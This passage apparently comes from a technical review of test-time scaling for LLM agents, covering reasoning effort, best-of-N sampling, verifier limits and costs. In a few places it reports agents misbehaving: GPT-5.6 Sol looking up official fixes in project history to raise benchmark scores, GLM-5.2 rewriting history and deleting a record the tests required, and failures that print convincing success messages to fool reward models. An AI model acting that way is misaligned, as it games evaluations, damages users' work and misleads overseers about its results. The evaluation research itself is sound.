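| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The comparison between the 8B agents is the strongest part of the study, and it is good evidence that training an agent to reason can improve its actions. The agents learned from the same actions, so the gap of 0.089 after both stages, about two achievements per game, comes from the plans. The imitation stage was essential because without it, the agent that could choose whether to plan planned far too much and performed worse than the one that never planned.

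The evidence against planning at every step is weaker. It comes only from prompted models, because the paper reports no trained agent that always plans. For the 70B model, planning every four steps and planning at every step also differ by less than one achievement. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, but this was partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own thinking.

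The 8B agent slightly outscored the best 70B agent with 85% fewer tokens, although only the 8B agent had trained on the game. Its planning was far from perfect. According to a language-model judge, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for good reason. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized it for planning, it planned less and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down much of what it has learned.

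### Why models reason for too long

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage unnecessary reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides reasoning into moves that bring the answer closer and moves that don't, such as repeating a check. If a problem needs 10 useful moves and the model writes 50 in total, 80% of them are redundant. The paper proves that, in this model of reasoning, a reward that depends only on the final answer leads to overthinking. Wei and colleagues trained their web agents with a group-based update that uses such a reward, so a successful purchase gets the same reward whether the agent wrote ten words or ten thousand.

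Extra steps can also introduce errors. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time. But breaking a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which accuracy therefore rises and then falls as the chain gets longer, and the best length is shorter for more capable models.

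Extra reasoning is mostly wasted on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as how many centimetres there are in a metre-long steel rod. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B used an average of 1,588 tokens on the easy questions, and its accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 98.1%. On hard reasoning problems, its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 47.7%.

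Web agents may have a similar limit. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested a Gemini-based agent on WebArena-Lite with different thinking budgets. Its success rate was about 24% with 256 tokens, 32.5% with 8,192 and 26% with 16,384. The drop between the last two is about 11 of 165 tasks, so it could be due to chance. When the model set its own budget, the success rate was 32.1%.

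### Does the pattern persist in current models?

Most developers now offer a setting for reasoning effort, and some of them train their models to limit length. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, point out that Kimi K3's training penalises trajectories that exceed a token budget. They tested eight models from 2026 at several settings each, but left out the "max" setting of the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much. These are the results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Terminal-Bench:

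| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

More effort clearly helps here, and the weakest model benefits most. Sol solved three fewer tasks at extra-high effort than at high, losing eight and gaining five, but that may well be luck because each task was run only once. Sun and colleagues checked whether such losses were due to chance on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, with four runs at each setting. Models still lost some tasks at higher effort, but about as often as chance would predict.

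The DeepSWE runs also show how poorly a second sample can substitute for longer reasoning. This table shows how often at least one of two attempts succeeded:

| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Two attempts at extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% |

For Luna, a single attempt at extra-high effort must succeed at least 35.3% of the time, since two attempts can at most double the success rate. That is over twelve times the rate for two low-effort attempts with a perfect selector. Many more low-effort samples might narrow the gap, but one would expect this kind of result from Mirtaheri and colleagues' theory.

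Higher reasoning effort can raise scores partly because models look up existing answers more often. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of several points, and five of the other seven models still scored higher at the highest setting tested than at their lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting tested, all eight models did worse once the fixes were removed.

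Higher effort also made agents check their own work more, though the extra checking often made no difference. The open model GLM-5.2 passed one Terminal-Bench task at lower effort, but at its maximum setting it checked more and also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the tests required.

Other benchmarks from 2026 give mixed results. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large-scale business data, every increase in reasoning effort helped the GPT-6 and Claude models, and going from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored best at medium effort (26.9, against 26.2 at high). Qwen 3.8 Max also did worse past medium, perhaps because longer reasoning filled its shorter context window sooner. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort helped both agents tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. However, Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic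 Agent Leaderboard, an evaluation project in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

Reasoning has a drawback when the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in the real-time game League of Legends. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort but only 6 at high effort, where its responses took more than twice as long. None of the models tested completed more tasks at high effort than at low. The counts are small, but delay is a plausible explanation, since a move that was right when the model began thinking may be wrong by the time it acts. Paglieri and colleagues' games paused for each turn, so delay didn't hurt their agents.

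Stronger models seem better at deciding when to reason more. In *TuringSpace* (2026), agents solve interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Raising the reasoning effort helped only some models. At medium effort, the more successful of the ten models tended to reason less overall but concentrated their reasoning on the hard puzzles. Choosing an effort level before starting is still difficult. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose one from the task description, the results were not consistently better than with a random choice.

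## When does sampling more candidates stop helping?

Each extra attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but the agent can submit only the one a verifier picks. At some point the verifier's mistakes limit the score, and further attempts add nothing or lower it. How soon this happens depends on how often the policy succeeds on its own and how often the verifier accepts a failed attempt.

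### The limit for a yes/no verifier

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If attempts are independent and each has some chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. For example, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

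Now add a verifier that accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and let the software submit a random accepted attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate. The verifier accepts any given attempt with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, where pt is the part that comes from correct attempts. It accepts at least one of the N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and a random accepted attempt is correct with probability pt/s. Multiplying the two gives:

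success = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Only the factor in square brackets depends on N, and it can't exceed 1. The fraction in front of it is therefore a ceiling that no number of samples can break. Here are the results for a verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2:

| Attempts | Pass@N, p = 0.4 | Submitted attempt correct, p = 0.4 | Pass@N, p = 0.05 | Submitted attempt correct, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
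| 1 | 40.0% | 32.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 72.7% | 56.0% | 17.1% |
| 64 | about 100% | 72.7% | 96.2% | 17.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 72.7% | 100% | 17.4% |

The verifier is equally good in both cases, but the weaker policy produces far more wrong attempts that it could accept by mistake. Out of 100 attempts at p = 0.05, it accepts 4 of the 5 correct ones and 19 of the 95 wrong ones, so only 4 of the 23 accepted attempts are correct. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, which is 4 here. For 90% of accepted attempts to be correct at p = 0.05, t/f would have to be 171. With t still at 0.8, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in 200 wrong attempts.

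Search works best when the policy already succeeds fairly often. If training raises the success rate p from 5% to 40%, the trained agent does better with one attempt and no verifier than the untrained agent can do with this verifier, however many candidates it samples.

In the first row of the table, the verifier lowers the success rate because the agent submits nothing when the verifier rejects its only attempt. Iyengar found the same effect with a real coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. One attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time, but only 25.1% when a language-model verifier had to approve it first.

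The formula describes a single task, and tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts solve 61% of the problems at least once, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts therefore help little on the hardest tasks, or on easy ones that the model usually solves without them.

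### How a scoring verifier can make results worse

Most reward models give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. The score reflects the candidate's real quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both good candidates and those whose scores are too high. With enough candidates, the one picked may be the one with the largest error, a problem called over-optimisation.

Take an invented example. An agent succeeds 40% of the time, and the reward model gives every success a score of 0.7. It gives nearly all failures 0.3. But 1% of all attempts are failures that look perfect, perhaps because the agent printed a convincing success message, and these score 0.95. Best-of-N then succeeds only if there is at least one real success and no perfect-looking failure, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.59^N:

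| Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 100 | 37% |

With this reward model, sampling eight attempts gives the best results, and sampling 100 gives worse results than sampling one. Someone who tested the reward model on only a few dozen attempts would probably find no flaws in it.

Iyengar proves the general rule that, as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. If nearly all of these attempts are correct, a scoring verifier can do much better than a yes/no verifier. If most are incorrect attempts that scored high by chance, the success rate falls. This probably explains why the small WebShop agent's results got worse as its beam search got wider.

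It is hard to tell in advance which of these will happen, because it depends on rare attempts. Iyengar predicted best-of-16 results on SWE-bench Verified from six attempts per task. The prediction was 2.4 points too high with the observed distribution of score errors and 7.4 points too low with a normal distribution. In the actual data, picking the highest-scoring attempt beat every acceptance threshold tested at 2 to 16 attempts, so the top scores were still informative at that scale.

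There is also a limit on how far selection can move an agent away from its usual behaviour. The usual measure is the KL divergence. Here it is the average, over the attempts that best-of-N submits, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under best-of-N than under the policy alone. To calculate it, rank everything the policy might produce by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of a single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The rank of the best of N has density N × u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of this density is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/N. This gives:

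divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for 4 attempts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with the number of attempts. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same output twice, so it should be nearly exact for long agent trajectories.

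The bound grows slowly, by at most about 0.7 each time N doubles. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-N gained at least as much as reinforcement learning for the same divergence. They also show that the selected output beats a fresh one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, even when the reward model ranks them. This limit is 80% for 4 attempts and 94% for 16, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few attempts.

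Best-of-N can choose badly even when the divergence is small. In the invented example, the divergence for 100 attempts is at most 3.6, yet best-of-N submits a perfect-looking failure 63% of the time.

### Longer runs and more samples on General AgentBench

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested how far extra computation helps when an agent doesn't know in advance what kind of task it will get. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks across search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use. The agent sees all 301 tools at once and has to work out which ones it needs, which alone makes the tasks harder. They tested ten models, and GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 with only the relevant tools to 47.1 with all of them.

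Five of the ten models, all from 2025, also took part in the scaling tests. In the tests of longer runs, whenever an agent tried to stop, the software told it to keep working until its history reached a set length. These are some of the results:

| Model and domain | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, search | 5.1% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 13.9% | 27.7% | 18.4% |
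| DeepSeek-R1, search | 20.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool use | 48.9% | 32.9% | 30.3% |

Longer runs do not consistently improve scores. Li and colleagues also tried having the agent summarise its history or giving it feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised most scores, but they still levelled off or fell as the runs got longer.

The test is slightly biased against long runs, because an agent that has already solved a task must continue and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The tool descriptions also take up tens of thousands of tokens, so some of the early gains may come from simply having enough tokens left to work on the task. The test is better evidence against forcing agents to continue than against letting them decide how long to work.

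In the sampling tests, each model made up to four attempts at every task and then had to choose one. In pairwise comparison, the model compared two attempts at a time and kept the better one. In majority voting, it picked the answer that most attempts agreed on. The table averages the results over the five models:

| Domain | One attempt | Pairwise comparison, 4 attempts | Majority vote, 4 attempts | Pass@4 |
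|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 66.4% |

Pass@4 averages almost 15 points above the single-attempt score. Pairwise comparison recovers about 31% of that difference and voting about 59%. The verification gap for pairwise comparison ranges from 5 points in coding to 16 in reasoning. The worst case is DeepSeek-V3.2 on tool use. Its pass rate rose from 60.1% with one attempt to 80.9% with four, but the attempt it picked by pairwise comparison was correct only 56.0% of the time.

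Li and colleagues conclude that neither longer runs nor more samples give consistent gains, which seems too pessimistic about sampling. Voting over four attempts beat a single attempt in all 20 combinations of model and domain, although pairwise comparison did worse than a single attempt in 5 of them.

They also report that GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that made them, perhaps because a model can assess its own work more easily. I would not read much into the size of this difference.

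The scoring counts a correct attempt as a failure whenever GPT-5 rejects it, even if there is only one attempt. On tool use, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 52.7% of single attempts, but the score with GPT-5 as judge was 18.0%. A selector that always had to submit an attempt would not lose those points.

Li and colleagues sampled up to 16 attempts from two of the models on coding and tool use. Pass@N kept rising and the gap remained. Voting began to level off, while pairwise comparison improved faster than before but still scored lower.

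### Whole attempts, single steps or beams?

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compared several search methods using the same agent and verifier. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and attempted 165 questions from GAIA. The verifier was a prompted language model, not a trained reward model. Each method sampled four candidates at a time, and the beam and tree searches used a beam width of 2.

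| Method | Score | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.8% | 92 |
| Best-of-N | 63.0% | 104 |
| Step-level best-of-N | 58.8% | 97 |
| Beam search | 57.0% | 94 |
| Tree search | 55.8% | 92 |

Best-of-N, the simplest method, did best. The team thinks this is because the more complex searches rely more on the verifier, which has to judge unfinished work repeatedly, whereas best-of-N needs only one judgement. If a verifier makes an unrecoverable error at 5% of steps, for instance, about 40% of ten-step attempts will fail.

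Beam search beat best-of-8 in Xi and colleagues' WebShop tests, but their reward model had been trained on WebShop and the purchasing tasks were short. Beam search is probably worth using only when the verifier judges unfinished attempts well.

The way the verifier chose also mattered. It could score each candidate separately or look at all of them together and pick one:

| Method | Separate scores | All candidates together |
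|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, final choice | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Step-level best-of-N | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Beam search | 53.9% | 57.0% |
| Tree search | 50.9% | 55.8% |

Beam search and tree search both did worse than a single attempt when candidates were scored separately. Comparing candidates with each other did better than scoring them separately all four times, though by only four to eight questions each time.

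The OPPO team suggests that step-level selection is better for the hardest questions, where it scored 38.5% against 30.8% for best-of-N. There are only 26 such questions, so the difference is two correct answers.

### How much better have verifiers become?

Newer verifiers try to get more out of each judgement. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, start from the problem that language models often give two attempts the same score. On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge produced a tie in 27% of comparisons. Their solution is to use the probability that the model assigns to every possible score, not just the score it would write down:

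R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ꜀ Σₖ Σ₉ p(v₉ | x, c, τ) × φ(v₉)

Here x is the task, τ is the trajectory, and v_g is the g-th of the G possible scores. The function φ turns a score into a number. C is the number of criteria, and K is the number of times the model repeats each judgement.

Suppose the model gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another attempt 60% and 40%. An ordinary judge scores both as 5. Averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives 4.9 and 4.6, which breaks the tie.

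Kwok and colleagues tested this on two attempts to speed up a database query. Only one agent had properly checked that its new query returned the same results as the original. In 100 repeated judgements, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The verifier, which used the probabilities on the same scale, preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With a 20-point scale, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times.

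Across many pairs of attempts, the improvements are smaller. Scoring on a 20-point scale instead of the coarsest one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating each judgement 16 times raised it less, from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Splitting the judgement into three criteria (whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs show errors) gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion, so the verifier still gets more than one pair in five wrong.

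On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The average attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time, the selected one 78.2%, and at least one of the three 84.4%. The verifier therefore gained 2.1 of the 8.3 points that a perfect verifier would have gained, or 25%. This gain of about ten tasks is probably not due to chance, since random picks would usually land within four or five tasks of the average. But someone with access to all three models could use Opus 4.5 alone, which scored 76.8%. Compared with that, the verifier gained seven tasks, or 18% of the possible improvement.

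This table puts the results on a common scale. The share recovered is the gain from selection divided by the gain a perfect selector would achieve.

| Verifier and test | One attempt | Selected | Perfect selector | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, pairwise, four domains | 31.6% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 31% |
| OPPO team, all candidates together, GAIA | 55.8% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 54% |
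| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

The newest verifier doesn't recover a larger share than the older ones, but the tests aren't equally hard. When an agent already succeeds on 83% of tasks, its remaining failures may be unusually convincing. The Terminal-Bench gain is also only three tasks.

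All of these verifiers mainly read a record of what the agent did. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built one that runs its own checks. It works like this:

1. The software replays the agent's commands to rebuild the final state of the computer.
2. One language model lists the claims the agent's solution depends on.
3. Another works out what the task requires, without seeing the agent's account of its work, and a critic looks for gaps in these requirements.
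4. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the evidence.
5. A fixed program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and the attempt with the best verdict wins.

The test of the new verifier used 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded attempts each. Every attempt passed in 50 tasks and none passed in 3, so choosing among attempts could affect the result only in the other 36. The new verifier chose a passing attempt in 30 of those 36 tasks, while LLM-as-a-Verifier, using the same underlying model, did so in 24. Including the 50 tasks where every attempt passed, the totals were 80 and 74 out of a possible 86.

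The new verifier thus chose correctly on half of the 12 contested tasks that LLM-as-a-Verifier had missed. How much of the available gain over a single attempt each verifier achieved depends on how often a random pick would have succeeded, which the paper doesn't give. If half of the attempts on contested tasks had passed, a random pick would succeed on 18 of the 36 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier would have achieved a third of the available gain and the new verifier two thirds.

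Two details of the comparison favour the new verifier. A task counted as a success if a correct attempt was among those tied for first place, and ties are more likely when a verifier chooses among a few verdicts than when it gives fine-grained scores. The shared model also doesn't output its probabilities, so LLM-as-a-Verifier ran without its main improvement. Using a different model that does output them, LLM-as-a-Verifier succeeded on about 28 of the 36 tasks. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck.

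The new verifier still failed in six cases. In two, it checked a wrong solution against data that the agent itself had produced. In two, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the other two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also describe a case where the official tests were too lenient. One attempt at writing a fast routine for a matrix calculation passed the tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix with entries around 10²³ for which the answer was wrong. They call this reward hacking, which seems too strong a term for a rounding error on such an extreme input. A verifier that correctly rejects such an attempt can still lose points on a benchmark, because the official tests count the attempt as a pass.

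The same verifier can also check an agent's claims while it is still working and report errors. This raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, and security tasks from 37 to 45 out of 50. Unlike selection, feedback can lead to a correct solution that was not among the original attempts, so pass@N no longer limits accuracy. But the agent without feedback didn't get the same extra computation, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

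### When to sample, combine or verify

A developer with a fixed budget can sample more attempts, combine attempts from several models or spend more on checking. In October 2026, Iyengar compared these options using public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of graded attempts to estimate how often each model succeeds and how often the verifier errs. It then predicts which plan will work best on new tasks, using the success formula extended to allow for shared mistakes.

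The best version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best possible plan in every setting. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets didn't allow even one attempt by the large model.

For the coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, the right amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. This makes sense, because rejecting a correct attempt does less harm when there are others to fall back on. SPLIT lost only 0.3 points, compared with 2.6 for a fixed threshold and 3.6 for a random choice among the attempts. A simpler version of SPLIT lost 2.4 points. It assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every task, but the verifier was in fact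 more lenient on easy ones.

Combining models helps only if the second model does better on the tasks where the first one keeps failing. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Combining them added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. The OPPO team got a larger gain on GAIA, where one attempt from each of four models solved 74.6% of the questions, compared with 69.1% for four attempts by GPT-4.1, even though the other three models were weaker on their own. But even across 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks remained unsolved.

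Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges, each with the t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 of the verifier from the start of this section, would accept 89.6% of correct attempts and 10.4% of wrong ones by majority vote. The ceiling for p = 0.05 would rise from 17% to 31%. Real judges often agree on the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, so the extra votes did not help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine votes added 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

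Training the policy can also make an existing verifier less reliable. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, because better models make subtler mistakes. Developers can correct for this in a reward model by raising the acceptance threshold, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust.

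The evidence on agents covers only fairly small numbers of attempts. Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 graded attempts by the same agent at each SWE-bench task, and collecting 64 per task would take about 32,000 runs. Nobody has yet shown whether a coding agent's best-of-N results keep rising, level off or start to fall at that scale.

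## Which gives more accuracy for the same cost?

Having an agent reason in writing before it acts usually improves its actions at lower cost than search does, because search requires models to read far more text. The difference shrinks when the software can reuse computation from text the models have already processed and the reward model is small. No published experiment seems to compare reward-model search with a trained reasoning agent at equal cost, so the best available answer combines cost calculations with experiments on parts of the question.

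### The price of one task

An agent's bill covers the tokens the policy reads, the tokens it writes, the calls to the reward model and the actions that run in the environment. The user's waiting time is a cost too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Reading new text | Rereading cached text | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
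| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

For all four models, writing text costs five times as much as reading it. Cached text, which the provider has kept in processed form, can be reread at a tenth to a fortieth of the normal price. Putting text into OpenAI's cache for 30 minutes costs 25% more than ordinary reading. Very long prompts can also cost more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's reading prices double above 272,000 tokens.

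Suppose a task takes ten steps. At each step, the agent reads a 3,000-token page and writes a 50-token action. A reasoning agent also writes a 500-token thought before each action. The table gives the policy's costs at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, excluding the cost of scoring. It assumes step-level search and beam search score actions before running them.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Actions run | Cost without caching | Cost with shared pages cached |
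|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no thoughts | 30,000 | 500 | 10 | 6.5¢ | – |
| One attempt with thoughts | 30,000 | 5,500 | 10 | 11.5¢ | – |
| Best-of-8 | 240,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 52¢ | 48¢ |
| Step-level best-of-8 | 240,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 52¢ | 14¢ |
| Beam search, 2 × 4 | 240,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 52¢ | 20¢ |
| Beam search, 8 × 8 | 1,920,000 | 32,000 | 80 | $4.16 | $1.04 |

Best-of-8 writes less than the reasoning agent but costs four and a half times as much, because it reads eight times as many pages. The thoughts add 5 cents to the cost of the task, which is less than a second attempt without thoughts would cost.

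Caching saves the most in step-level search. All eight candidates at a step respond to the same page, so the model reads it once at the higher cache-writing price and seven more times at a twentieth of the normal price. Each extra candidate per step adds only 0.8 cents to the task. Five candidates per step cost about as much as one candidate with a thought, so that is the roughly fair comparison. Caching saves less for whole attempts, which share only their first page, and beam search falls in between because it has to read a new page for every attempt it keeps.

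The 8 × 8 beam search, the size that did best in Xi and colleagues' tests, costs nine times as much as reasoning even with caching. (They call AgentPRM more compute-efficient than its baselines, but those are other ways of scoring candidates.)

The reward model adds to the cost because it must process about 244,000 tokens to judge eight finished attempts. That costs 49 cents if the reward model has the same price per token as the policy, which nearly doubles the total cost, but only 2.4 cents at the price of GPT-6 Luna. In step-level search, where the candidates share a page, a reward model at Luna's price adds less than a cent.

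Many agents keep all earlier pages in context, so they read 3,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 30,000 at the tenth. Without caching, this raises the cost of reading from 6 cents to 33 cents per attempt. Caching cuts that to about 9 cents, which makes long agent runs affordable.

Running the environment can matter as much to the total cost as the tokens. OpenAI charges 3 cents for a 20-minute session in its smallest container, an isolated computer for running code. Eight separate attempts would cost 24 cents in containers, while a single attempt or a step-level search needs only one container.

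### Waiting time

Parallel attempts can cost more and still finish sooner. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, the reasoning agent spends 55 seconds writing. Eight attempts without reasoning, run in parallel, take 5 seconds plus scoring time. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's total time also includes the time its tools take, so token counts alone don't measure the wait. If every page took two seconds to load, both agents would need another 20 seconds.

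In their study of effort levels, Sun and colleagues put a price on waiting:

full cost = bill + hourly wage × tokens written / (3,600 × tokens per second)

If time is valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, or about 0.9 cents per second, the reasoning agent's 55 seconds cost 51 cents. Adding its bill of 11.5 cents brings the full cost to 63 cents. For parallel attempts, only the tokens of the longest attempt should count toward the time, so best-of-8 with a small reward model costs about 59 cents, slightly less than reasoning. Step-level search costs about 19 cents, although it also has to stop for scoring ten times.

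This assumes that someone is waiting for the result. If a job runs overnight, the extra time adds no cost and the reasoning agent is cheaper again. Developers can also pay for speed. For example, Anthropic's fast mode makes Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

### When does training pay for itself?

Training is a one-off cost, while search costs extra on every task. If both agents are equally accurate, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost of training is:

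break-even = extra training cost / saving per task

The extra training cost is the cost of training the policy minus the cost of training the reward model, since search also needs a trained model. Suppose training the policy costs $6,000 and training the reward model costs $1,000. Compared with best-of-8 and a small reward model, the reasoning agent saves 43 cents per task, so it recovers the extra $5,000 after about 12,000 tasks. Compared with cached step-level search, it saves less than 3 cents per task and takes roughly 180,000 tasks to break even. If that search uses four candidates per step instead of eight, it costs less to run than the agent, and the extra training cost is justified only if the agent is more accurate.

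The training figures are invented but plausible for a small project. OpenAI lists fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, an older model, at $25 per million tokens. One pass through 9,460 trajectories, the number Wei and colleagues used for imitation, would cost about $8,400 if each were as long as the reasoning agent's attempt. The same pass would cost about $1,700 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. (OpenAI has closed this service to new users, so most developers who want to train a policy now need an open model.) Reinforcement learning adds the cost of practice attempts, which is $5,750 for 50,000 attempts at 11.5 cents each, not counting the updates to the model.

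Labelling data for a reward model also takes compute. With five rollouts from each of ten steps, as in Xiong and colleagues' method, labelling one attempt takes 225 further steps, as many as in more than 22 whole attempts. The compute used to build the reward model doesn't affect the comparison if both approaches use the same one. Choudhury used one reward model both to train the policy and to search, so the only extra compute was for reinforcement learning.

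At 100 tasks a day, the trained agent takes four months to reach the 12,000 tasks at which it breaks even. By then, the developer may want to switch to a newer base model and would have to repeat the training. A reward model may also need retraining to work with the new base model.

### Experiments with matched budgets

The nearest thing to a fair test comes from Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They asked whether an agent should spend a given number of tokens on longer thoughts, more candidate actions or more steps. The policy was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, on 62 randomly chosen WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps. Prompting it to write a thought before each action had already raised its success rate from 14.8% to 23.8%. From there they tried three ways to use more computation:

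- More interaction: when the agent said it was finished, the software told it to check again, and it could continue acting.
- Longer thoughts: at every step, the software told the agent to wait and think again, one to four times.
- More candidates: at every step, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions and carried out the most common one.

More interaction raised the success rate from 23% to at least 28%. For a similar number of tokens, longer thoughts and extra candidates each raised it by less than three percentage points. Longer thoughts levelled off at about 26%, and extra candidates gave the smallest gain despite using the most tokens.

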